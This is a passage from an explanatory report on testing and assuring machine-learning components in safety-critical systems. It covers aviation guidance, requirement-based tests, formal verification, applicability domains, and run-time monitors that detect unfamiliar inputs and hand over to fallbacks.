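Engineers can estimate how common rain is, and perhaps how often a lens cracks, but an attacker will pick whichever input makes the system fail. A representative sample of the operational space therefore provides no evidence about attacks, so testers have to search the adversarial space for the worst case.

### What European aviation rules would require

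According to Pai, aviation regulators normally set numerical failure limits only for hardware, while for software they require a stricter development process the more severe the effects of a failure would be. Pai expects them to require both for learned components.

The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, is guidance for applicants and not yet a binding rule. Stefani and colleagues list its objectives on coverage. Developers must state how complete and representative their data need to be, then verify that the test data cover the whole operating domain to that standard. For representativeness, EASA anticipates statistical tests, including the chi-squared test that proved useless on the collision-avoidance data. It also anticipates pairwise coverage of the domain's parameters. EASA sets no numerical thresholds for representativeness, so applicants must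 propose and defend their own.

EASA proposed formal rules on 10 November 2025 in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA describes the notice as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* gave February 2026 as the end of the consultation and named the US Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing, Thales and Amazon among the group that helped develop the text.

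The notice covers only supervised and unsupervised learning, in systems that assist people or work in a team with them. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, reinforcement learning and generative AI are to be covered later. EASA plans a second notice in 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) described the agency as moving toward such domain-specific requirements. EASA also proposed a third issue of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August 2026.

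The industry standard ED-324 / ARP6983 is still a draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target date of 31 December 2026, with supporting information and worked use cases due six months later.

### Tests derived from requirements

Once testers have chosen a combination of conditions, they need to know what the system should do there, which a written requirement can specify. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) uses requirements of the form "if a condition holds in the input, the network shall behave in a certain way." One, based on the Virginia driving code, is that the network shall not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. The law requires a longer distance and may require braking, but the team chose a weaker rule so that any behaviour that breaks it also breaks the law.

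Nobody can write "in the same lane" as a formula over pixels, because lane markings, light and vehicles vary too much. The team gets around this by generating images:

1. They label the training images with the terms used in the requirements, either automatically or from existing human labels.
2. They select the images that satisfy a requirement's condition and use them to fine-tune an image generator.
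3. They generate new images that should satisfy the condition, run the network on them and check its output against the requirement.

Researchers wrote 23 requirements for four datasets: handwritten digits, faces, simulated driving and photographs from ImageNet. For digits and faces, they paired features that occur together in under 1% of the data. On the first three datasets, classifiers labeled 92% of the generated images as meeting their condition. The researchers then ran 1,000 tests per requirement, repeated this ten times, and found failures for 17 of the 19 requirements.

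The digit classifier had a held-out accuracy of 99.49%, but it passed fewer than 90% of the tests with very thick sevens. This illustrates the safety engineers' argument, since a rare style of writing hardly affects the overall score. The ImageNet requirements were more lenient: a classifier passed if it gave any of 59 bird labels to an animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs. Three classifiers with accuracies of 85% to 87% passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of these tests. Their remaining errors are more serious than most, because the classifiers mistook a bird for something that isn't a bird.

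Some failures were false alarms caused by the generated test images. One requirement was that the car accelerate at a green light with no vehicle within 10 metres. The team inspected 30 failures, and in all of them the generator had placed a vehicle within that distance. After they trained the generator without images of vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that image also had a vehicle within 10 metres. They estimate that false alarms made up at most 11.5% of all tests across the requirements with many failures.

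Another requirement, that the car slow down whenever a red or yellow light controlled its lane, was itself wrong. The network often violated it, but the failing images showed red lights too far away for a driver to have reason to brake yet. Mozumder and colleagues suggest adding a distance limit, such as 25 metres. Engineers can therefore use a test to correct their description of the domain as well as the network, but only if a person looks at the failures and recognises that the network behaved sensibly.

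People often use learning because they cannot write down the right behaviour, and critics can raise this against the approach. Safety engineers answer that they can still write down parts of that behaviour. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) starts from the requirement that a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. For the learned part, this becomes a rule that no box drawn around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. Testers can measure this, but a detector that drew no boxes would comply, so they also need a rule about missed pedestrians.

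Hawkins and colleagues expect a cancer-screening system to have requirements on its rates of true and false positives, set with human experts' performance in mind. These requirements do not define what a tumour looks like, so engineers need labelled examples to check them. Covering the domain for such a system therefore means running a separate held-out test in each region. The separate results are more informative than a single average, but engineers cannot test regions that have no labelled cases.

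### Proof for every input in a region

If engineers could keep dividing the inputs into smaller classes and test every class, they would eventually cover every input. Formal verification achieves the same coverage by calculation. An engineer gives the network, a region of inputs and a property to a program called a verifier, which either proves that the property holds for every input in the region or returns an input that violates it.

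A small network shows how this is possible. It has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. Its two internal units compute max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x), and its output is their sum. The property is that the output never exceeds 1. Sampling could never settle this, because there are infinitely many inputs, but two cases are enough:

- If x is at least as large as y, the second unit gives 0 and the output is x − y, which is at most 1.
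- If y is larger, the first unit gives 0 and the output is y − x, which is also at most 1.

A quicker method is to bound each unit separately. Each can reach 1, so the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it does not use the constraint that the two units cannot both be active.

Each additional unit of this kind can double the number of cases. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a method that postpones splitting into cases and often avoids most of it. They applied it to networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 such units and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, cases. They proved, among other properties, that a network advises a strong right turn for every position and speed in a region where another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

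No sampled test can give that level of assurance, which holds regardless of how often the inputs occur. But the proof covers only the stated property and region, so it would not reveal that a strong right turn was bad advice in some part of the region, or that a sensor had reported the wrong position. Nor does it cover any parameter left out of the description of the domain. The engineer also has to describe the region in terms of the network's inputs, which is easy for distance and speed but not for the presence of a vehicle in the same lane in a photograph.

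Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, use verification when nobody can state the right answer. They start from the idea that networks can be wrong in many ways, while correct answers tend to be alike. If independently trained networks agree on every input in a region, including inputs far from the training data, they are more likely to be right there. The procedure has three steps:

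1. Train several networks on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training.
2. For each pair, ask a verifier whether any input in the region makes their outputs differ by at least a given amount. Raise the amount if the answer is yes, lower it if the answer is no, and repeat until this gives the pair's largest possible disagreement.
3. Average each network's disagreements with the others, remove the quarter of the networks with the highest averages, and repeat until the remaining networks disagree about equally.

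The team tried this on four tasks. All the networks did well under training conditions, but many failed under the new ones. In the table, "good" means that a network also did well under the new conditions.

| Task | Training conditions | New conditions | Good networks among the candidates | Selected, all good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Track extends 2.4 units each way | Up to 10 units | 5 of 16 | 3 |
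| Driving a car out of a valley | Nearby goal, slow start | Higher goal, car rolling away from it | 12 of 16 | 5 |
| Controlling internet traffic | Initial sending rate 0.3 to 1.5 times capacity | Up to 8 times capacity | 7 of 16 | 3 |
| Adding two of ten numbers | Numbers from −10 to 10 | −1,000 to 1,000 | 5 of 10 | 3 |

Picking the same numbers of networks at random would yield only good ones in all four tasks about once in 60,000 attempts. The addition task was somewhat artificial, however, because the team built its pool from the five best and five worst of 50 networks.

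They also replaced the verifier with 1,000 sampled inputs, keeping the same removal rule. Sampling selected the same three networks in the pole-balancing task, but in the valley and traffic tasks it sometimes kept bad networks because it missed the inputs on which the networks disagreed most. Searching for large disagreements by following the networks' gradients did better than chance but also let bad networks through. Verification was therefore worthwhile in some tasks and unnecessary in at least one.

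This verification takes considerable computation. The traffic task required 24,000 queries to the verifier, 12 of which hit the 12-hour time limit, even though the network has only 30 inputs, far fewer than an image has pixels. With all known exact methods, the worst-case time per query grows exponentially with the size of the network. Verifiers that always give a definite answer also handle only networks built from simple piecewise-linear units.

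Amir and colleagues also acknowledge that agreement does not guarantee correctness. Networks trained on the same data can learn the same spurious correlation and give the same wrong answers. The procedure could also discard a good network that solves the task in an unusual way. In the addition task, where sums can range from −2,000 to 2,000, three networks that the procedure kept had worst errors of 57 to 85 in a sample of 5,000 new inputs. Their worst errors were below 0.5 on inputs like those in training.

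## The case for letting data and models mark where a test result holds

Covering a whole operating domain takes many tests, each with a known right answer. It is easier to test where data exist and publish the score with a map of the inputs it applies to. The helicopter engineers do a simple version of this when they use rules to mark a weight estimate as invalid outside set limits. Chemists call the region inside such limits a model's applicability domain.

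The main argument for mapping where a test result holds is that it can be done without knowing the right answers. Foresters who predict a rainforest's biomass from satellite images may have measured a few hundred plots, while their biomass map has millions of cells. They can't check the prediction in most cells, but they can calculate how closely each cell resembles the measured plots. Without that information, users are likely to assume that the published accuracy applies everywhere.

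### Four ways to draw the boundary

The simplest boundary is a range box, which contains every input whose variables all lie between their lowest and highest values in the training data. A convex hull is tighter, and with two variables it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the training points. A third rule accepts inputs within a set distance of the nearest training point, and a fourth accepts inputs where the training points are dense enough.

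Suppose a model has two input variables and nine training points. Four points are the corners of a square from (1, 1) to (2, 2), four more are the corners of a square from (8, 1) to (9, 2), and the ninth is at (5, 9). The middle is empty. The distance rule here requires a training point within 1 unit, and the density rule requires three within 2 units.

| Input | Location | Range box | Convex hull | Distance to nearest point | Points within 2 units |
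|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | Inside the left square | In | In | 0.7: in | 4: in |
| (5, 4) | The empty middle | In | In | 3.6: out | 0: out |
| (2, 8) | Upper left | In | Out | 3.2: out | 0: out |
| (5, 8.5) | Beside the lone point | In | In | 0.5: in | 1: out |
| (0.5, 1.5) | Just left of the left square | Out | Out | 0.7: in | 4: in |

The box and the hull both include the middle, where there is no data, and exclude an input right next to four training points. With many variables, the hull also excludes almost every new input, and researchers disagree about what this implies. The distance and density rules differ only beside the lone point. The density rule is more cautious there, because a single training example could be mislabelled and doesn't show how the right answer varies nearby.

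All four rules use only the variables the developers recorded, so the take-off in unusually warm air would pass all of them. The distance and density rules also need cutoffs, and the ones in this example are arbitrary.

### The dissimilarity index

In 2021, Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed a way to derive the cutoff from the accuracy test itself, in *Predicting into unknown space?* They call the resulting region the area of applicability. The calculation starts with a dissimilarity index for each new input:

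1. Put all variables on a common scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Then multiply each variable by its importance in the trained model, so that a difference in an unimportant variable counts for little.
2. Find the distance d from the new input to the nearest training point.
3. Find the mean distance d̄ between all pairs of training points.
4. Divide the first distance by the second:

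dissimilarity index = d / d̄

The index is 0 for an exact copy of a training point and has no upper limit. In the example, if the two variables are already on a common scale and equally important, d̄ is 5.35. The input in the empty middle then has an index of 3.61 / 5.35 = 0.67, and the one beside the lone point has an index of 0.09.

The threshold comes from cross-validation. Developers split the data into groups called folds, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. For each training point, they calculate the index using the nearest training point in a different fold. This measures how much the point differed from the data used to train the model that predicted it. The threshold is the largest of these values after removing outliers, defined as those more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile.

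If the developers leave out one point at a time, eight of the nine points have a neighbour 1 unit away, which gives them an index of 0.19. The lone point's index of 1.42 is an outlier, so the threshold is 0.19 and the empty middle lies outside the area of applicability. If they instead leave out one whole group at a time, every held-out point is at least 6 units from the rest, so the lone point is no longer an outlier. The threshold rises to 1.42, and all five inputs in the table fall inside the area.

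The measured error is usually higher for the larger area, because predicting a whole missing group is harder. With the same data and model, a developer can report a high accuracy for a small area or a lower accuracy for a large one, but it would be a mistake to report the high accuracy for the large area.

### Matching the test to the map

Environmental scientists have argued for years about which cross-validation method to use, because their measurements tend to cluster around roads, research stations and well-funded countries. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) collects examples of how much the choice matters. It reports scores as R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the measured values. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For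 a global map of soil nematodes, R² was 0.46 with random folds and 0.19 with spatial folds, which hold out whole areas. For forest biomass in central Africa, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the method.

Supporters of spatial folds argue that random folds place test points next to training points, so a model can score well by copying nearby training values. Wadoux and colleagues replied in 2021 that spatial folds create artificial gaps and exaggerate the error, and recommended testing on a random sample of the mapped area instead. Linnenbrink and colleagues agree that only such a sample gives an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy. But many maps rely on databases that were not designed as random samples.

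For these cases, they recommend folds that match the prediction task. Developers measure how far each map cell is from its nearest training point, then choose folds so that the distances between held-out points and the remaining training points have a similar distribution. In the two-variable example, the empty middle is 3.6 units from the nearest data. Leaving out single points mostly tests predictions over 1 unit, which is too easy, and leaving out groups tests predictions over 6 units or more, which is too hard.

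The same distances show how much extrapolation a map requires. Linnenbrink and colleagues compare the distances from map cells to training points with the distances among training points, using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of values must shift to match the other. If every training point is 1 km from its nearest neighbour and every cell is 5 km from the nearest training point, the Wasserstein distance is 4 km. A large gap inside the convex hull and a new region outside it both raise this figure, so Linnenbrink and colleagues treat interpolation and extrapolation as two ends of a continuum.

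The test used simulated forest biomass in part of the Amazon basin, so the true value in every cell was known. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted biomass from 28 variables. Each of four sampling patterns was repeated 100 times. Random folds underestimated the error when the samples were clustered, and spatial folds overestimated it when the samples were spread evenly. Matched folds came close to the true error in three of the patterns. In the fourth, all the samples came from one region and the predictions were for another. Matched folds underestimated the error there because no split of the data could reproduce conditions that the data did not contain.

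Limiting the evaluation to the area of applicability brought the estimates closer to the true error. Random folds give such good scores because they leave each held-out point with close neighbours. This also lowers the dissimilarity threshold and shrinks the area, so the high accuracy holds only for the cells most similar to the samples.

The simulation covers one region and one type of model, and two of the three researchers helped develop the methods they recommend. But earlier simulations by several groups, including Wadoux's, also found that random cross-validation folds give overly optimistic results for clustered samples. Linnenbrink and colleagues acknowledge that a missing variable can make their method's results misleading too.

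### Boundaries inside a network

Distances between raw photographs mean little because moving the camera slightly can change thousands of pixels without changing what the picture shows. A trained network converts the pixels into internal values, or activations, that usually vary less with such changes. Engineers can record these activations for the training images and use them instead of the pixels to draw the boundary.

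*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on testing with activations, which include versions of most of the rules above. One method by Rossolini and colleagues works like a range box. It records the lowest and highest output of each internal unit during training and lowers its confidence when a new input pushes units outside those limits. Another counts how many of the nearest training examples belong to the class the network predicts. A third estimates how common each activation is in the training data. A measure called surprise adequacy compares a new input's activations across several layers with those of the training set. All these measures can miss an unfamiliar input if the network gives it the same activations as a familiar one.

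Many of the surveyed papers instead use activations to judge whether a set of tests is thorough. Programmers often measure what share of a program's statements their tests execute. In 2017, DeepXplore applied this idea to neural networks by counting a unit as covered once any test raises its output above a threshold. If the tests activate 900 of 1,000 units, coverage is 90%. Later versions of the measure divide the range of each unit's outputs on the training data into sections and count the sections that the tests reach, or count particular combinations of active units.

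If high coverage meant that a network had few undiscovered errors, it would be valuable evidence for inputs without labels. The studies that Guo and colleagues review mostly fail to support this:

- Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between coverage based on units' outputs and the rate of errors on natural inputs. They attributed the success of high-coverage tests to the way testers had generated them, which resembled an attack on the network.
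- Dong and colleagues found only a weak link between coverage and robustness, and Zheng and colleagues found no strong link between coverage and fairness.
- Coverage based on surprise adequacy correlated with errors in a study by Yan and colleagues. But Jahangirova and colleagues found it less sensitive to errors than mutation testing, which checks how many small deliberate changes to a model a set of tests can expose.

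The analogy between units and program statements is weak because a statement does the same thing each time it runs, while a unit can contribute to both right and wrong answers. Activation distances are therefore somewhat useful for measuring how unfamiliar an input is, but a high coverage figure is poor evidence that a test result extends to new inputs.

Some systems have an internal model that engineers can check more directly. The planner in a self-driving car predicts where nearby vehicles will be over the next few seconds, and the car's sensors then measure where they went, which tests the predictions without human labels. If the planner predicts that a car will continue at 20 metres per second for two seconds, but the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the prediction is 10 metres off. Engineers can group such errors by speed, road type and weather to map where the predictions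 are reliable. They can also run the predictive model forward from situations that no one has recorded, such as a car cutting in unusually late, and test the planner's response. However, any mistakes in the predictive model carry over into these simulated tests, and sensor data cannot show what would have happened if the self-driving car had made a different manoeuvre.

### Tests that withhold part of the data

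Developers can check a claim about a gap in their data by withholding examples to create a similar gap where they know the answers. There are three common ways to choose what to withhold:

- Interior values of a variable, such as all flights recorded between 6,000 and 8,000 feet. The 4,096 withheld sums in the arithmetic experiment are a two-variable version.
- Combinations of values that are each familiar separately. A vision system could train on rainy days and dry nights, then face rainy nights.
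- Whole clusters, such as one hospital's patients or one family of materials.

The withheld gap should be about as wide as the gap the system will face in use, for the same reason that cross-validation folds should match the map. Developers usually retrain on all the data before release, so the test evaluates their training method, not the exact model they release.

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) ran a large experiment of this kind in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. They used four image datasets in which a few numbered factors, such as an object's size, colour and position, determine each picture. A network had to recover these factors from the image. The datasets contain every combination of factors, so the team could withhold any part from training and still know the right answers.

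In each test, the team made about 30% of the images available for training. The most realistic dataset, MPI3D, consists of photographs of objects on a robotic arm that can take 40 positions along each of two axes. For interpolation, the team withheld every image in which at least one factor had a chosen interior value, such as position 5, 15, 24 or 34. For extrapolation, they withheld the highest values, such as positions 36 to 39. For composition, they kept only images in which at least one of the two positions was below 6, so the training images covered every position on each axis but never combined two positions of 6 or above. Just over half of the withheld pairs lie outside the convex hull of the training pairs.

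The table gives the average R², in percent, for ResNet-50, a standard image network that had no prior training on other images. The random column is an ordinary held-out test.

| Dataset | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D shapes (dSprites, rotations below 90°) | 100.0 | 81.0 | 98.7 | 68.6 |
| 3D shapes in a room (Shapes3D) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 62.8 |
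| Generated faces (CelebGlow) | 99.3 | 79.5 | 89.3 | 48.6 |
| Objects on a robotic arm (MPI3D) | 100.0 | 26.3 | 29.4 | 22.0 |

The ordinary test scores are almost identical, so the differences in the other columns can't be predicted from them. Schott and colleagues suggest that Shapes3D is easier because the walls, floor and object always appear in about the same place, so a network can read a colour from a fixed spot. On MPI3D, it must first find the arm. None of the 17 methods they tried did well on all the tests. The best interpolation score on MPI3D was 72.2%, from a network first trained on ImageNet. Prior training on a larger version of ImageNet raised ResNet-50's extrapolation score on MPI3D from 22.0% to 54.1%, but its composition score fell slightly.

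Part of the MPI3D result may come from the test itself. The dataset numbers its object colours from 0 to 5, and the interpolation test withholds colour 3. A network could predict an unseen colour's number only if the numbering followed some visible order. The order is clear for positions, so the networks' errors there are easier to interpret as failures to learn how the images vary.

When one factor was beyond its training range, the networks usually predicted a value for it that was closer to the training average than the true value was. Their predictions of the other factors were nearly as accurate as in the ordinary test, though they varied more between networks. An applicability map may therefore need a separate boundary for each output, because a network that misjudges an object's position could still be right about its colour.

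These networks date from 2021 or earlier, and the broadest prior training in the experiment used only ImageNet. Their scores don't indicate how well today's much larger models, trained on far more varied images, would perform. Testers can still use the method on those models if they know which images to count as withheld.

### When a trusted theory justifies a prediction

Engineers often have to make predictions for conditions where they have no data, such as the load on a bridge nobody has built. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) explains when to trust such a prediction. The prediction must agree with existing data and also rest on a theory, such as the conservation of energy, that is known independently to be reliable in the new conditions. The theory usually contains less certain parts, such as a formula for how a material stretches.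 Engineers may use those parts only within the range where they have tested them.

These two requirements are compatible because the whole system and its uncertain part have different variables. A new building may have an untested shape and height, while its steel stretches no more than steel has in many laboratory tests. Predicting how the building will behave is then an extrapolation, even though it uses the formula for steel within its tested range.

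Oliver and colleagues illustrate this with a weight on a spring and a damper, a device that slows motion. Someone pulls the weight 4 units from rest and releases it. Newton's second law is the trusted theory:

mass × acceleration = −k × position − c × velocity

The spring constant k and the damping constant c belong to the uncertain parts. The engineers have nine recorded positions for a mass of 1 and nine for a mass of 2, and they want the maximum speed for a mass of 5. In the simulated system that supplies the data, the damper warms up as it works and c changes with temperature. The engineers don't know this formula. What they may conclude depends on what else they know:

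- In the first case, they believe the equation is exact and only k and c are unknown. The best fit to the data for mass 1 has small errors, but the measurements are so precise that several recorded positions would have a chance of about one in a million or less. The engineers must reject the model, since they can't explain its errors and therefore can't say how large the errors will be for mass 5.
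- In the second case, they know that the damping formula is wrong but not why. They could let c vary randomly by enough to cover the data. They would still have no reason to expect the same variation at mass 5, so they can't make a justified prediction.
- In the third case, they have noticed the damper getting warm. A heavier weight loses energy more slowly, so the damper should stay cooler and c should vary less. The variation measured at mass 1 should then be more than enough for mass 5.

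The engineers can test the last idea. When c varies, all the recorded positions for both masses become plausible. When they fit the data for mass 2 separately, the standard deviation of c falls from 0.041 to 0.023, as the explanation implies. They then predict the maximum speed for mass 5, and the true value lies within the range that is likely under the model.

The second and third cases have the same equation and recorded positions. The only difference is a reason for the error, which engineers learned by touching the damper rather than from the records.

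All four boundary rules would place mass 5 far outside the data, but the damper would not move any faster than it already has. With the best-fitting constants from the first case, k = 2.95 and c = 0.8, the maximum speed is about 5.0 for mass 1, 3.8 for mass 2 and 2.6 for mass 5.

The example favours the method because its designers built a system in which the explanation was correct. Two masses are also little evidence for a trend. Oliver and colleagues warn about unknown unknowns as well. If an extra source of friction mattered only for heavy weights, neither the data nor their recommended sensitivity checks would reveal it.

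### Whether a learned model can meet this condition

A learned component can meet the condition if it is part of a trusted theory. Chemists use density functional theory to calculate the energy of a molecule from the distribution of its electrons. The theory is exact except for one term, the exchange-correlation energy, which they have to approximate. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (Akashi, Sogal and Burke, 2025) reviews attempts to learn that term from data.

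Nagai and colleagues trained a network to approximate the exchange-correlation term in density functional theory, using only three molecules, and tested it on 144 others. Its average error in the energy needed to break a molecule into atoms was 4.8 kilocalories per mole, compared with 6.2 for SCAN, a leading formula designed by people. A second version, which was constrained to satisfy several proven mathematical properties of the exact term, had an error of 3.6. Although it was trained only on molecules, it also reached a stable answer for all 48 solids in another test, while the first version failed to do so for six of them. Predictions for chemical reactions need an error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole, so neither version was accurate enough for every purpose.

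The success has the same explanation as the damper's. The network receives the electron density and not the names of the atoms, so a new molecule can consist largely of densities that were in its training data. The failures in the review also fit this explanation. In a simplified one-dimensional model, a network trained on single electrons never worked for pairs, since a lone electron has no other electron to interact with. DM21, a network from DeepMind, did well on more than 100,000 systems, but other researchers later found that it was less accurate for water clusters and transition metal compounds. Akashi and colleagues say that chemists can tell whether a prediction was an interpolation only after checking it. The trusted equations make these predictions more credible, but chemists still have no reliable way to mark where the learned term holds.

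A network that learns everything from examples has no part that rests on independent evidence. It may have learned a regularity that holds far beyond its data, but its accuracy on the data doesn't establish this. Schott's networks scored almost 100% and then failed on new positions. Developers who rely on such a network are like the engineers who didn't know why their damper formula was wrong. To do better, they would have to identify what the network has learned and find a separate reason to believe it holds in the new conditions.

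Many systems fall between these cases. A planner can use ordinary mechanics to calculate that a truck travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared will need 40 metres to stop, even if no truck in its data braked from that speed. But its prediction of whether the driver will brake at all is learned only from records of other drivers.

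## The case for detecting the unfamiliar in use and falling back

Testers can use held-out data, a written domain or a trusted theory to examine inputs before the system receives them, but they cannot do this for unmodelled cases, because nobody has thought of them yet. Some researchers conclude that no list of test cases will ever be long enough, and that a safe system must detect unfamiliar inputs in operation and switch to something simpler.

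In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes a robot that learned to make coffee on counters holding only mugs and ingredients. One day a vase is in the way. The training data don't show whether breaking it would be good, bad or harmless. Developers can add vases to the data, but the same problem will arise with the next object they left out. The world also changes, so a system may face a situation that was impossible when it was trained. A person could decide what to do about the vase, but people can't watch every action of every system, and they may react too late. Plaut therefore wants systems to recognise unfamiliar or uncertain situations, ask for help, and act cautiously until it arrives.

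### Guards around an untrusted component

Safety engineers reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing is not enough for critical systems, because engineers also need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties they require. Engineers know these things about ordinary software but not about neural networks. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the point to self-driving cars in *Models Are Central to AI Assurance* (2024). These cars plan their actions using a model of their surroundings produced by learned perception. The model has to be accurate, but in their view nobody can assure that it is.

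*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) proposes treating every learned component as an untrusted black box and having a separate guard check it during operation. It also recommends defence in depth across the wider system, so that no single failure can cause an accident.

A guard can greatly reduce the amount of testing, because

rate of uncaught failures = rate of failures × share of failures the guard misses

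Suppose engineers want fewer than one uncaught failure in 100,000 hours. To show this with 95% confidence for the component alone, they need about 300,000 hours of operation without a failure. With a guard, they could show that the component fails less than once in 1,000 hours, which takes about 3,000 hours without a failure. They would also need to show that the guard misses fewer than one failure in 100, which takes 299 deliberately provoked failures, all caught. But the provoked failures must resemble those that occur in use. Engineers can provoke known kinds of failure, but they want the guard mainly for unknown kinds.

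Some guards are simple. For example, planning a route through a city is hard, but a few lines of ordinary code can check the route for closed roads. Perception has no such simple check, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard for it may itself have to use AI. They ask for a guard that differs from the main system, since two similar networks could overlook the same pedestrian.

### Score, threshold and fallback

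A guard that looks for unfamiliar inputs is called a run-time monitor, and most work in four steps:

1. The monitor gives each input a score for how familiar it seems. The simplest score is the classifier's highest probability. If the classifier rates an image 94% cat and 6% dog, the score is 0.94. Other monitors compare the network's activations with those from training. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, which counts standard deviations from the centre of the class and allows for correlations.
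2. Engineers choose a threshold using familiar inputs that they kept out of training. To accept 95% of 10,000 such inputs, they sort the scores and reject the 500 least familiar.
3. In operation, the monitor compares each new score with the threshold.
4. If the input fails, the system ignores the component's answer and uses a fallback, such as stopping, calling a person or running a simpler program.

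A monitor can miss an unfamiliar input or raise a false alarm on a familiar one, and a stricter threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the probability that a random familiar input scores as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses at random has 0.5.

The fallback needs as much thought as the score. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue of checks from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) ask developers to pair each kind of problematic input with a response in a table, and to set a time limit for detection that suits the response. A car at 20 metres per second travels 200 metres in the ten seconds a driver might need to take over. The right response also depends on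 the system, because an aircraft in flight cannot safely stop as a coffee robot can.

### Why most alarms are false

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, even a small false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than genuine ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, used 14 image models to test monitors that rely on a classifier's outputs. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, the monitors missed over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. The table assumes a miss rate of exactly 60% and 100,000 inputs.

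| Share of inputs that are unfamiliar | Unfamiliar inputs caught | Unfamiliar inputs missed | False alarms | Alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 4,500 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 400 | 600 | 4,950 | 7.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 60 | 4,995 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 6 | 5,000 | 0.08% |

Catching more of the unfamiliar inputs would do little to reduce the share of alarms that are false. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a monitor that catches every one but also flags 5% of familiar inputs will be wrong in 98% of its alarms. At the original catch rate, half of the alarms would be genuine only if the monitor flagged no more than one familiar input in 2,500. With a camera that takes ten images a second, a 5% false alarm rate means about one false alarm every two seconds. This may be acceptable if the fallback is to take another picture, but not if it is to brake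 hard.

Engineers also rarely know which row of the table applies to them, although statistical methods such as Good–Turing estimation can give some idea of how often new kinds of input will appear.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues compared three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The first checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach. The second measures four properties of the image, including brightness and saturation, and rejects extreme values. The third rejects activations in the network's last layer that fall outside the ranges seen in correct detections.

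The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. By the team's strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. Every column in the table gives percentages of the images except the last, which is calculated from the others.

| Monitors | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
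|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Activations | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors rejected about half of the wrong answers, but also 39% of the right ones. They removed 9.7 points of error, only slightly more than the 8.2 points that rejecting the same number of images at random would have removed. Only the activation monitor was clearly better than chance. But the position monitor is meant to enforce the conditions under which the network is supposed to work, and a network can still be right outside those conditions.

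The ranking changed when the team added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The image-property monitor rejected every image, while the activation monitor caught only 6% of the errors. But the image-property monitor also rejected four-fifths of the network's correct answers in medium fog, and it missed five-sixths of the errors in medium frosted blur. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another but reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

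### Asking for help

Plaut and collaborators tested monitors on a program that had learned to play CoinRun, a simple video game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the program still dodged enemies skilfully but ran past the coin to the right-hand wall. The researchers then let the program hand over to a more capable player for the rest of the level, and compared ways of deciding when to hand over.

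Several sophisticated detectors did no better than handing over at random at the start of a level. Plaut suspects that these detectors were designed for more obvious changes than a small coin in a new place. One of the two best methods asked for help when the program's most likely action had a low probability. The other ignored the input and asked with a fixed probability at every step. This second method worked because a program that misses the coin keeps playing for longer, which gives it more chances to ask. It would be useless if pursuing the wrong goal did immediate damage.

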